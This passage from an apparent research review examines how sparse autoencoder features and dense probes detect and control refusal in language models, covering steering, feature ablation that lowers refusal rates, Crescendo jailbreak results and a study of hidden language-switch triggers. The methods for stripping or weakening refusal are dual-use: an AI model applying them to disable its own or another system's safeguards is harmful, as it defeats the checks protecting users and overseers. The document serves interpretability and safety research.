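The choice of method also affects which features rank highest. The paper ranked SAE features once with the classifier and once with the difference in means. The two lists shared 50% of their top 10 features but only 16% of their top 500. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, two random lists of 500 would share about 3%, so 16% is still well above chance. The strongest few features depend less on the method than the longer list does, and a claim that hundreds of particular features make up the refusal direction would need to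 hold under more than one method.

The harmful and ordinary prompts also differ in form. Most of the harmful ones ask for instructions, such as how to build an untraceable gun, while the ordinary ones ask for facts, such as the speed of light. At layer 9, the top features for harmful requests mostly concern step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions, so they may reflect this difference as much as harm.

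Even so, the two groups of features had different effects. Setting the top 250 features for harmful requests to zero at layer 20 cut the refusal rate on those requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every request about its instructions. Setting the other 250 features to zero cut the refusal rate on requests about instructions from 100% to 35% and left the rate on harmful requests at 95%. Many of the requests about instructions that the model no longer refused got evasive answers rather than disclosures.

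Adding r to requests about the model's instructions changed the wording of its refusals. Words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size, and the model still refused more than 80% of the requests. Part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals, because the word list includes "I cannot provide". The direction r therefore carries some information about how the model refuses, so a single feature that represents only the decision to refuse would not match it perfectly.

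### A shared component

Defenders of a single refusal direction can reply that different vectors work because they all contain the same component. In a simple model, this would explain the results of Joad and colleagues. Suppose each of the 11 category directions has length 1 and is the sum of a component along a shared direction c and a part of its own, with these separate parts perpendicular to c and to each other. If every pair of category directions has a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.71 with c.

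Adding any one category's direction moves the activation along c by 71% of the added length, and adding a longer vector makes up the shortfall. Removal can't be scaled up in this way. If the model's refusal signal lies entirely along c, removing one category's direction leaves half of the signal in place. The average of the 11 directions has a cosine of 0.96 with c, because the parts specific to each category largely cancel out, so removing the average leaves only 8%. Under these assumptions, any of the directions can cause refusal, but only their average can reliably prevent it, which is roughly what the experiments found.

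In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways: by taking a difference in means, by training a vector to make the desired replies more likely, and by training one to favour desired replies over undesired ones. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then looked for the connections between the model's attention and MLP blocks that carry each vector's effect. For the difference-in-means vector, about 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect when all the others were held at their values without the vector.

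The sets of connections for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. The set found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%. The vectors therefore act through nearly the same parts of the network. This does not prove that they share a component, because one connection can carry many directions, but the cosines between them are consistent with one. If the remaining parts of the vectors are orthogonal, two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 can each have a cosine of 0.32 with a common direction, and two with a cosine of 0.42 can each have a cosine of 0.65 with it.

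A shared component probably does not explain everything, because removing several independent directions in Gemma-2-2B worked better than removing r. Joad and colleagues also found that after they removed a safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. The evidence fits a large shared component with some additional mechanisms better than either a single direction or 11 separate ones.

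This affects which direction a sparse feature should match. In the simple model, a decoder vector exactly along the shared component c has a cosine of 0.96 with the average of the category directions but only 0.71 with each one, so it would look like a mediocre match for an r computed from one category of requests.

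## Whether the features that detect also control refusal

To find out whether a feature controls refusal, researchers have to change it and check whether the model's refusals change. Neither a high AUC nor a decoder vector close to r shows that the model uses the feature when it refuses. A feature's AUC for harm would stay the same even if it were disconnected from everything after it in the network.

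### Upstream, downstream or beside

A feature that predicts refusal may be upstream of the decision to refuse, like a weapons feature that the model uses to assess the request. It may be downstream, like a feature that prepares the words "I cannot" after that decision. Or it may share a cause with the decision without influencing it, like a feature for instructions in a dataset where all the harmful requests are instructions and all the harmless ones are questions. On such data, all three features can have an AUC of 1.0.

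Two experiments can tell them apart. One changes the feature and measures the activation's component along r at a later layer. The other changes that component and measures the feature.

| Position of the feature | Changing the feature | Changing the component along r |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Changes the component along r | Leaves the feature as it was |
| Downstream | Leaves the component along r as it was | Changes the feature |
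| Beside | Leaves the component along r as it was | Leaves the feature as it was |

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, changing harm features weakened refusal features, which suggests that the refusal features are downstream. A downstream feature can still affect the reply, for example by determining its first word, so a feature's position alone does not show how much control it has.

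Different methods also work best for detection and control. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares single features built for concepts chosen in advance with pretrained SAEs on 15 tasks and ten language models. Features built from differences in activation were the best detectors, while features built from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation, were best at changing the model's behaviour.

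### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for refusal on a set of requests if the model stops refusing them when the feature is removed. It is sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Both are matters of degree, measured by the change in the refusal rate.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of hidden triggers that make a model switch language, makes a similar distinction. It calls a feature a "detector" if it identifies the trigger well, and a "causal handle" only if removing it suppresses the switch or adding it produces the switch. A feature can pass one of these causal tests and fail the other. Suppose features A and B are both active on every harmful request and on no harmless request, so each has an AUC of 1.0. If the model refuses whenever at least one is active, each feature is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. If it refuses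 only when both are active, each is necessary but not sufficient.

In work on removing refusal from real models, *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this kind of redundancy, with some features staying dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. A feature may therefore contribute to refusal even if removing it alone has no effect.

Both tests need controls, because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction omits the residual error and so changes the model even if no feature is altered. *LLM Forensics* therefore compares the refusal rate after removing a feature with the rate under the unmodified reconstruction. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests normally, 90% with the reconstruction and 85% with the feature removed as well, the feature accounts for 5 of the 13 percentage points lost. Adding the residual error back avoids the drop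 caused by the reconstruction.

A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so the experiment has to be repeated with random features of matched size. If the experiment adds a feature's vector, the random vectors should have the same length. If it removes a feature, the random features should also be active about as often and as strongly as the tested one, since removing a feature that is never active changes nothing.

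Testing on harmless requests shows whether adding a feature makes the model refuse dangerous requests in particular or refuse more in general. Tests of general capability matter because a model may stop refusing when it is damaged. If it produces nonsense, a search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count the reply as an answer.

A feature may also change more than refusal. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), steering SAE features for one concept in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had the expected effect on that concept but also significantly affected others. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* reports that the HalluSAE method predicted which answers were wrong and strongly shifted the model's preference between answers, yet 95.5% of its non-zero features failed a check for artefacts such as format and topic. So a feature can predict and influence a behaviour without representing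 the concept researchers had in mind.

### The hedge and the opening word

Kazei provides the clearest case of detection and control separating between sparse features, although the refusals concern unanswerable questions. Qwen3-1.7B received 784 factual questions, answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Kazei compared the refusals with the wrong answers and ranked the SAE features in three ways:

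- by their activation when the encoder received the probe direction, scaled to the length of a typical activation
- by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with the probe direction
- by the standardised difference between their mean activations on refusals and on wrong answers

The feature that differed most between refusals and wrong answers was what Kazei calls a "moment" hedge. It was active on 82% of the refusals and 12% of the wrong answers, an on-off AUC of 0.85. Feature 2191, the only one in the top eight of all three rankings, has an on-off AUC of about 0.75. Its decoder vector promotes the word "As", which opens nearly all of these refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). The hedge ranks above this opener feature by on-off AUC, but of the two, only the opener feature has a demonstrated effect.

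Event dates could explain part of the hedge's AUC. All 147 refusals concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but 156 of the 402 wrong answers concerned earlier ones. A feature that was active on all questions about later events, and only those, would have an AUC of 0.69 without containing any information about refusal. But even if all the wrong answers that activated the hedge were about later events, its AUC on those questions alone would still be 0.81.

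The opener feature's AUC also depends on the scoring method. Kazei projected the activations onto the feature's decoder vector, which skips the encoder and its threshold, and got an AUC of 0.895, not far below the dense probe's 0.944. Combining this projection with the probe did no better than the probe alone.

Kazei pushed activations along different directions on 201 held-out questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the push was about a fifth of the activation's length, 64% of replies opened like a refusal with the opener feature's direction and 29% with the probe direction. A vector trained to produce such openings reached 97%. Its cosine similarity was 0.64 with the opener feature's decoder vector and 0.22 with the probe direction.

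Two directions can detect refusals about equally well but differ more than twofold in how often a push along them changes the opening of the model's response. Kazei's original probe read activations after the model's final normalisation step, while the pushes took place before it. A second probe, trained on the activations before that step, was about as accurate (88.9% compared with 89.4%), but a push along its direction changed the opening on 41% of the questions, compared with 92% for the original direction.

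Pushing the activations along the opener feature turned 30% of 30 wrong answers into full refusals, the same share as for the probe direction. Forcing the reply to start with "As", without changing the activations, converted 37%, and forcing "No" converted 27%. The simplest explanation is that the feature selects an opening and the model then continues from it as it would from any other text. With only 30 questions, a rate of 30% is compatible with true rates from about 15% to 49%, so real differences between these methods could have gone undetected.

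Kazei repeated the pushes with three random directions of the same length and with a probe trained on shuffled labels. These controls produced refusal openings on at most 40% of the questions and full refusals on at most 13%. Pushes in the opposite direction came closer to testing whether refusal depends on these directions. Under the controls, 29 or 30 of 30 refusals remained, compared with 6 to 12 under the probe, opener and optimised directions. But a push can drive the activation far beyond the point where the feature is zero, so it is a stronger change than removing the feature. A larger push along one of the random directions also turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, so the size of a push can be enough to stop refusals.

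Pushing the model towards refusal also reduced the number of correct answers. When pushed along the opener feature, the model still gave the right answer to between 50% and 77% of the 30 questions it had answered correctly before, often after an opening that sounded like a refusal.

Kazei concludes that only the opener feature causes refusal and that its neighbours, including the hedge, just correlate with it. The evidence about the hedge is indirect, because Kazei never pushed activations along its decoder vector. A strong push along the opener feature drove the hedge's activation to zero, and the replies still opened like refusals. The hedge is therefore not needed for such an opening, but adding it might still cause one.

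The apology feature had its own test, with 30 replies at each of two settings. None of the replies opened with an apology, but eight of the 60 (13%) became refusals. At the stronger setting, 13 of 30 (43%) began with "There", another common refusal opening. Both rates are close to the highest that the control directions produced, so the apology feature is a better-tested example of a weak effect than the hedge.

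This single-feature test was run only on Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei steered Gemma 2 2B along the probe direction. At moderate strengths, this turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Kazei did not test whether any of these directions matches the one for harmful requests.

### Strengthening a refusal feature

The most detailed test of a single feature on harmful requests is in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024). They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini and examined its refusal of a request for Molotov cocktail instructions. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the reply. They then strengthened candidate features on 250 requests from the WildGuard test set and chose the one that raised refusals of unsafe requests most consistently.

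In the main tests, they held this feature at a fixed high value on every token. The Crescendo attack in the table leads the model towards harmful content over several turns. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| | Unchanged model | Moderate strengthening | Strong strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
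| Success rate of Crescendo attacks | 56% | 43% | 33% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The feature, found in a single reply about a Molotov cocktail, is clearly sufficient to produce refusals across many kinds of harm. But strengthening it did not help the model distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests was 52 percentage points in the unchanged model, 50 with moderate strengthening and 28 with strong strengthening. If we treat the model's refusals as an on-off detector of harm, its AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.75 and then to 0.64. Strengthening the feature by the same amount on every request is much like lowering a detector's cut-off, which catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms.

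O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the loss of accuracy. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than the other options. The researchers also strengthened a feature for Western philosophy to test whether the loss was specific to refusal, and this could reduce accuracy even more. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value everywhere, and is only weak evidence that refusal and general ability depend on the same features. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, as refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests rose from 60% to 80% while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

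A system prompt that told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety cut the success rate of Crescendo attacks to 29% and left MMLU accuracy at 68%. It was less effective on single WildGuard requests, where the model refused 70% of the unsafe ones. The feature therefore had no general advantage over this short prompt as a safety measure, although that does not weaken the evidence for a causal effect.

### A search that starts from the refusal direction

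*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the experiment with new SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers found r using Arditi and colleagues' method, then searched for features at the same layer. They collected the features that were active on several tokens of one example refusal, tried each one, and kept the most effective for each model.

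The researchers used the refusal direction to decide where to look, then chose the feature for the same effect they later reported, so this is not an independent discovery of a refusal feature. The result shows that a dictionary can contain a feature with this effect, but not that someone would have found it by browsing the dictionary or ranking its features by AUC.

The table gives refusal rates without and with the chosen feature. The mixed set combines harmful requests from several sources with harmless ones from Alpaca.

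| Model and test set | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 60% → 76% | 4% → 10% | 55 → 66 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26% → 40% | 4% → 18% | 22 → 22 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 42% → 67% | 1% → 11% | 41 → 56 points |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 69% → 95% | 3% → 52% | 65 → 43 points |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 41% → 55% | 4% → 31% | 36 → 24 points |
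| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 76% → 93% | 1% → 29% | 75 → 65 points |

In the smaller model, the gap grew on two test sets and stayed the same on the third. In the larger model, it shrank on all three. A lower cut-off could also explain this pattern, since it helps a model that refuses too little and harms one that already separates the two kinds of request well.

As a control, steering with a random feature almost eliminated refusals, for example reducing them from 76% to 1% on the harmful requests in the mixed set for Qwen3-4B. The researchers take this as proof that the choice of feature matters, and it does rule out that steering with any feature causes refusals. But it also suggests that the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model. With the chosen feature, refusals rose with steering strength up to a point, then fell to near zero. The study counts refusals by searching for fixed phrases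 and reports no capability scores for the steered models, so it cannot show how much the chosen feature damaged the model at the strength used.

### Reducing false refusals

Over-refusal is a more demanding test because the intervention must change some refusals and leave others in place. In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025) added the decoder vectors of individual SAE features to the model at specific layers and measured how each affected refusal. They identified features associated with harmful compliance, safe compliance and triggers of refusal. They report that intervening on a single feature reduced false refusals while preserving safety and general capability, and did so better than earlier methods based on dense directions.

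If this holds up, a single feature can do more than move the cut-off for refusal. Raising the cut-off would reduce refusals of harmful requests as well as harmless ones, unless the model refused the harmful ones by a wide margin. Jailbreaks are an important control because a change that reduces over-refusal can make disguised harmful requests more likely to succeed, even if the model still refuses plain ones as often as before.

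### Features upstream of the refusal direction

The features in the steering experiments on Phi-3 Mini and Qwen3 came from the text of refusals, so they may have more to do with writing a refusal than with deciding on one. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for earlier causes in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They took the component along r at layer 15, on the last template token, as the refusal signal. For each feature i at layer 5 they computed

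gᵢ = Σₜ (∂(r̂ · x at layer 15) / ∂xₜ at layer 5) · dᵢ

where t runs over the tokens of the prompt. A large positive gᵢ means that adding a little of the feature's decoder vector to the prompt would raise the refusal signal ten layers later. This score uses the model's own computation, so a feature beside the decision should score near zero however high its AUC is.

They applied it to three handmade prompts that the model answers but comes close to refusing. On a request for a strategy for hugging someone, the highest-scoring features included sexual content, sexual violence and domination, and those with strongly negative scores concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures. The highest-scoring features included death and infectious disease on a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, and scams and fakery on one about getting a client to pay for a service.

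Adding one of the top features to the prompt tokens made the model refuse, usually for a reason that matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature, the model declined because the experiment might involve a dangerous pathogen. With the scam feature, it declined to explain how to scam people, although the prompt contained no such request. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal.

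A commenter on the post objected that the refusal may be determined before the model generates a justification, so the stated reasons are weak evidence of why it refused. This is a fair objection to relying on the wording of the replies, but the gradients and the measured rise in the refusal signal do not depend on that wording. The matching reasons are also unsurprising, since the researchers changed only the prompt tokens, which the model still attends to as it generates the reply.

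The experiment shows that the scam feature is sufficient for refusal on three prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and that handmade prompts are not representative. They did not use prompts that the model already refuses, where they expect the refusal signal to be saturated and the gradient to carry little information. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the scam feature is necessary for refusing real requests about scams.

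These topic features would probably rank low by AUC, because each is likely active on only a small share of harmful requests. A search for features with an AUC above 0.8 would then miss them, even though they can cause a refusal.

### AUC and effect together

The table shows both properties for the features in these experiments. The AUCs for the Qwen3-1.7B features in Kazei's study are for refusals of unanswerable questions.

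| Feature | AUC | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Opener feature (Kazei) | 0.75 on-off, 0.895 by projection | Strong on the first word, but about 30% full refusals |
| "Moment" hedge (Kazei) | 0.85 on-off | Untested, but not needed for a refusal opening |
| Apology feature (Kazei) | Not reported | Similar to the strongest control directions |
| Refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini (O'Brien and colleagues) | Not reported | Strong, with many false refusals and lower accuracy |
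| Chosen features in two Qwen3 chat models (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*) | Not reported | Moderate to strong, with more false refusals |
| Topic features in Gemma-2-2B (Lee and colleagues) | Not reported, probably low for harm in general | Strong on three borderline prompts |

The opener feature has both a fairly high AUC and a strong effect on refusal, at least when the score is the projection onto its decoder vector. There is good evidence that directions in the full activation can combine a high AUC with a weak effect. Kazei's second probe, for example, lost half of the effect and almost none of the accuracy. A single sparse feature can probably do the same, but this is unproven because the best candidate, the hedge feature, was never tested with its own intervention. The topic features suggest that a low AUC with a strong effect is also likely,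 but Lee and colleagues measured only their effect.

No study here reports both the AUC and the causal effect of the same sparse features for harmful requests. The features that researchers tested were far from a random sample, since most came from the text of a refusal or from a search for large effects. It is therefore unknown whether features with a higher AUC tend to influence refusal more, or how often the feature with the highest AUC controls refusal.

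## How to run and read the test

To test the detection claim, a researcher scores the best sparse feature and a dense probe on the same requests, then compares the whole dictionary with an untrained one. Much of the work is choosing the requests, split and token before computing any AUC, because each choice can change an AUC by more than the gap between the feature and the probe.

### Choosing the requests

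A study should state whether it tests for harm or for refusal, and include both harmful and harmless requests, with some of each refused and some answered. A workable test set has 250 requests in each of these four groups (500 harmful and 500 harmless in total), plus more for training. Researchers should label refusals by reading the replies, because lists of refusal phrases miss many refusals.

The harmful and harmless requests should also match in topic, length and format. One way to do this is to write two harmless partners for each harmful request. The first keeps the phrasing but changes the subject. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had GPT-4o write partners of this kind, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The second partner, such as a question about how airports detect bombs, stays on the same subject to control for topic.

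Ordinary probes did badly on the rewrites. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer to separate one harmful dataset from Alpaca or Dolly, which are both sets of everyday instructions. These probes were at least 98.6% accurate on requests from the original datasets, but they labelled 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

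Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn shallow patterns more than harmfulness. This is convincing for the probes they trained, but no harmless training request was phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged the probes from relying on phrasing. DeepMind's probe, which was trained on dangerous text under both labels, had an AUC of 0.999 on new sources. The rewrites therefore belong in the training data as well as the test data.

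A text-only classifier can check the finished dataset with little compute. On Wang and colleagues' unmatched data, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate. If a classifier using word counts is almost as accurate as one using activations, the requests need more matching before anyone scores a feature.

### Splitting the data and fixing the settings

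Smith and colleagues point out that spurious cues predict the label even in new requests from the same sources. A random split therefore cannot expose these cues, so the test needs sources and phrasings that are not in the training data.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) trains on all but one of 13 benchmarks, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It cites earlier work in which AUCs were 8 to 16 points lower (on a scale of 100) under this scheme than under ordinary cross-validation. Only four of the benchmarks contain both malicious and benign prompts, so the paper ranks each benchmark's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. This makes the AUCs comparable, but a classifier can raise its AUC by detecting differences in format between a benchmark and the pool instead of malicious content. Matching each source's harmful prompts with harmless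 ones avoids this problem.

Results for each source matter as much as the average. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, David and Fomin added an instruction to read the message carefully. The average AUC changed by less than half a point, but AUC fell from 83 to 63 on one benchmark and rose on two others.

Near-duplicates can also leak between training and test data. Mei and Ma group them before splitting so that all variants of a prompt end up in the same split. For the same reason, a harmful request and its harmless partners should be in the same split.

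Every classifier should use the same layer, token and pooling method, with the same text around the request. When David and Fomin appended an instruction to classify the input, a linear probe's AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 in Llama. If the dense probe were read with such an instruction and the SAE feature without it, their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

Researchers should choose the feature, its sign, the number of features k and the strength of regularisation using only the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats feature selection inside every fold of its cross-validation. Selecting the features once on all the training data would let the validation requests influence the choice. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of this kind, because they used test AUCs to decide which SAEs and values of k to study. They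 relied on trends across many datasets, which reduces the effect of the leak, but a study with one dataset cannot do this.

Each chosen classifier is then scored once on the held-out data. To get confidence intervals, bootstrapping resamples whole groups of related requests with replacement and recomputes the AUCs, at least a thousand times. The difference between two classifiers' AUCs should also be computed on each resample, because many of the same requests are difficult for both, so the sampling errors in their AUCs partly cancel. With 500 independent requests of each kind, an AUC of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.88.

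Deciding in advance what counts as a match also helps. A nonsignificant difference may only mean that the test was too small. David and Fomin instead tested whether two instructions were equivalent to within two AUC points, and the same test could be used to compare a feature with the dense probe.

### A ladder of probes

Comparing the single feature and the dense probe with intermediate classifiers, all trained and tested on the same split, shows where the information is lost.

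| Input to the classifier | What its AUC helps isolate |
|---|---|
| Best single feature | Whether one feature is enough |
| k selected features, with k = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 | How many features share the information |
| All features | Whether many weaker features add to the selected ones |
| Reconstruction | Whether the sum of the active decoder vectors keeps the information |
| Residual error | Whether the part that the SAE leaves out also contains it |
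| Full activation (dense probe) | How well a linear classifier can do without the SAE |

For the best feature, adding the AUC before thresholding shows the threshold's share of the gap.

An AUC that rises with k is weak evidence that the SAE learned a cluster of harm features, because random dictionaries also improve as k grows. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, going from one feature to five raised the average accuracy from 0.72 to 0.85 for the trained SAE and from 0.69 to 0.80 for the SAE with a random decoder. The test should therefore report the same score for a null dictionary at each k. Randomly chosen features from the trained SAE are a useful second control, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* averages five random selections for each k.

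The probe on all features can reproduce any linear score on the reconstruction, so it should fit the training data at least as well as a probe on the reconstruction does. If it does worse on the test data, it has probably overfitted, since it may have 16,384 weights compared with 2,304 for the probe on the reconstruction. Stronger regularisation should then narrow the gap.

The test suggests that the SAE left information out only if the AUC is low for the reconstruction and high for the residual error. A high AUC for the residual error is not enough on its own, because the features may do just as well, as in Anthropic's bioweapons study.

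A gap between the best feature and the dense probe also does not show that the model spreads the concept over many directions, because an SAE can fall short of the probe even when the concept has only one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations in which every concept has exactly one true direction. Dense probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts had an average AUC of 0.9999 and an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88.

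The dense probe's AUC has a similar limit, because a probe can rank requests well without recovering the quantities that produced the activations. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, the linear probe's AUC stayed high while a measure of how well its outputs matched the true factors fell to 0.07.

### The count as a curve

A count at one threshold depends on an arbitrary choice, so a study should report the whole curve,

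N(t) = number of features with an AUC of at least t

for t from 0.5 to 1. Every feature in the dictionary should enter the curve, with its sign fixed on the training data. If researchers first select features for their high scores, the share that passes says little. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) takes the 150 top-ranked features from each SAE and, for this reason, does not count it as a result that all of them pass its threshold.

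Two other curves belong on the same plot. The first comes from shuffling the harm labels a few hundred times and recomputing N(t) each time. The activations stay the same, so features that are near-copies still pass or fail together, and the shuffles show how much the count can vary by chance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this idea to the best feature. The largest difference in mean activation between two sets of text was 31.55. Under shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55 in 200 shuffles. Each shuffle also takes the largest difference, so the comparison accounts for the search through the dictionary.

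With 500 requests of each kind, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.57, so the shuffled curve falls to zero well before 0.80. A null dictionary of the same size is needed to account for random directions that lie partly along r.

The null features should be active as often as the learned ones, and matching the average is not enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with 131,072 random directions and used one threshold for all of them. The average number of active features per token was close to the SAE's (122.6 and 127.8), but the median for the random version was only 50, and 11% of its features were never active on the sample used to set the threshold. Giving each random feature its own threshold, so that it is active as often as one learned feature on ordinary chat text, would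 avoid this mismatch. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* likewise matches each control to a feature's activation rate.

A null dictionary can also fail completely, which would make any trained SAE look impressive next to it. One of Korznikov and colleagues' random-decoder SAEs for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and had an accuracy of exactly 0.500 for all three seeds. Its random vectors were drawn with the same covariance as real activations. When they were drawn uniformly instead, accuracy reached 0.685. Trying both methods and reporting the stronger null is a sensible precaution.

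A decision rule written in advance makes a strong null harder to explain away. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* committed to keeping its title only if the SAE significantly beat the random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. On its biomedical matching tasks, the SAE beat the random dictionary by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score between 0 and 1, so learned dictionaries can clearly do better than a random one.

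### What each feature adds

Even if the number of passing features is far above both nulls, the features may be copies of one another. To check, we can compute the correlations between them separately within the harmful and the harmless requests, and group the features that correlate strongly, for example above 0.7. Correlations over all requests together would be misleading, because any two good detectors track the label and so correlate even if they aren't copies.

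The next step is to add features one at a time, starting with the best one. Each round adds the feature that raises the AUC on validation data most, and the search stops when the gain is no longer distinguishable from zero. Features with an AUC near 0.5 should stay in the search, since they can help by cancelling noise in others.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a more formal method called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but is made without using the labels. A classifier receives the features and their knockoffs, and a feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful to the classifier than its knockoff. The guarantee against false discoveries depends on imitating the features' joint distribution accurately, which is difficult when most activations are zero.

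The paper applied this to sentiment, using 512 features from a model with 70 million parameters. One of its top ten features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. If the two classes were equally common, that feature was inactive on at least 89.6% of each class, so its AUC could not have exceeded about 0.55. A count of features with AUC above 0.80 would have excluded it.

### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. A researcher tests a dictionary of 16,384 features on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests from held-out sources. The dense probe has an AUC of 0.99, and a word-count classifier has an AUC of 0.70. No feature has an AUC above 0.60 when the labels are shuffled.

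| Invented result | Learned dictionary | Null dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best feature | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| AUC of 20 selected features | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Features at 0.70 or above | 1,250 | 1,080 |
| Features at 0.80 or above | 400 | 310 |
| Features at 0.85 or above | 3 | 0 |

The claim that the activations separate harmful from harmless requests still holds, and wording explains little of the result. The best single feature falls short of the dense probe by 0.13, which is far larger than the uncertainty. It is unclear whether training made that feature good, since a random one does nearly as well.

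The results support only a weaker form of the claim that a small set of features is enough. Twenty learned features do better than 20 random ones, so training the dictionary helped. But the learned features misrank 3% of pairs, compared with 1% for the dense probe, so they would fail a requirement to be confidently within 0.02 of the probe. Results for 50 and 100 features would show whether larger sets close the rest of the gap.

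The claim that 400 features represent harm fails because a dictionary of random directions produces 310, or 78% as many. If the random directions are independent, their count would vary by only about 17 from one draw to the next, so the surplus of 90 is probably not due to chance. But it doesn't identify 90 real harm features, because we can't tell which of the 400 belong to the surplus.

The null's best feature matters as much as the number of null features above 0.80. If random features followed the Gaussian model from the theory section and 310 of them were above 0.80, the best would be at about 0.94. The learned feature, at 0.86, would then be worse than the best random direction, and the two counts alone would not show this.

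Suppose instead that the null count at 0.80 were 5. Random alignment could not explain the 400, so the researcher could conclude that training produced hundreds of features that differ between the classes. Those features could still be copies of a few signals, or respond to a cue that the matching missed. The conclusion about the single feature would not change, because the gap between 0.86 and 0.99 would be the same.

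If one feature had an AUC of 0.98 instead of 0.86, the count would hardly matter. That feature would have to be active on at least 96% of harmful requests, and its AUC would be far above the best one under the null. With this many requests, the interval for its difference from the dense probe would probably fit within a margin of 0.02, so the detection claim would hold. The geometric and causal claims would still need separate tests.

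### From results to readings

Each pattern in the table has a natural interpretation and at least one alternative. The last column gives a test that would help decide between them.

| Result on held-out sources | Natural reading | Rival explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best feature matches the dense probe and clearly beats the best null feature | One feature suffices for detection | The feature responds to a cue that all harmful sources share | Score it on new harmless partners with the same phrasing or subject |
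| The best feature falls short, but 5 to 20 features match the dense probe | A small set suffices | The SAE split one concept into several features | Train a smaller dictionary and see whether the features merge into one |
| The AUC rises slowly over hundreds of features, and all features together match the dense probe | Many features are needed | The model has a compact concept that this SAE learned badly | Repeat with other layers and seeds, and with an SAE trained on chats |
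| The reconstruction falls well below the dense probe, and the residual error scores high | The dictionary omits part of the signal | The reconstruction holds the signal, but its probe learned weights that do not transfer | Train a new probe on reconstructions of some held-out requests and test it on others |
| The dense probe is near 1 on familiar sources but drops sharply on new ones | The dense probe learned the dataset | The new sources contain subtler or different kinds of harm | Train a dense probe on some requests from the new sources and test it on others |

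In the last row, a low score for the new probe would support the rival explanation, because it would suggest that the signal is hard to read from the new requests. A high score would show that the signal was there and that the old probe used something else. Even then, the old probe may have learned real signs of harm that are absent from the new sources, so the test also needs the old probe's scores on matched harmless requests.

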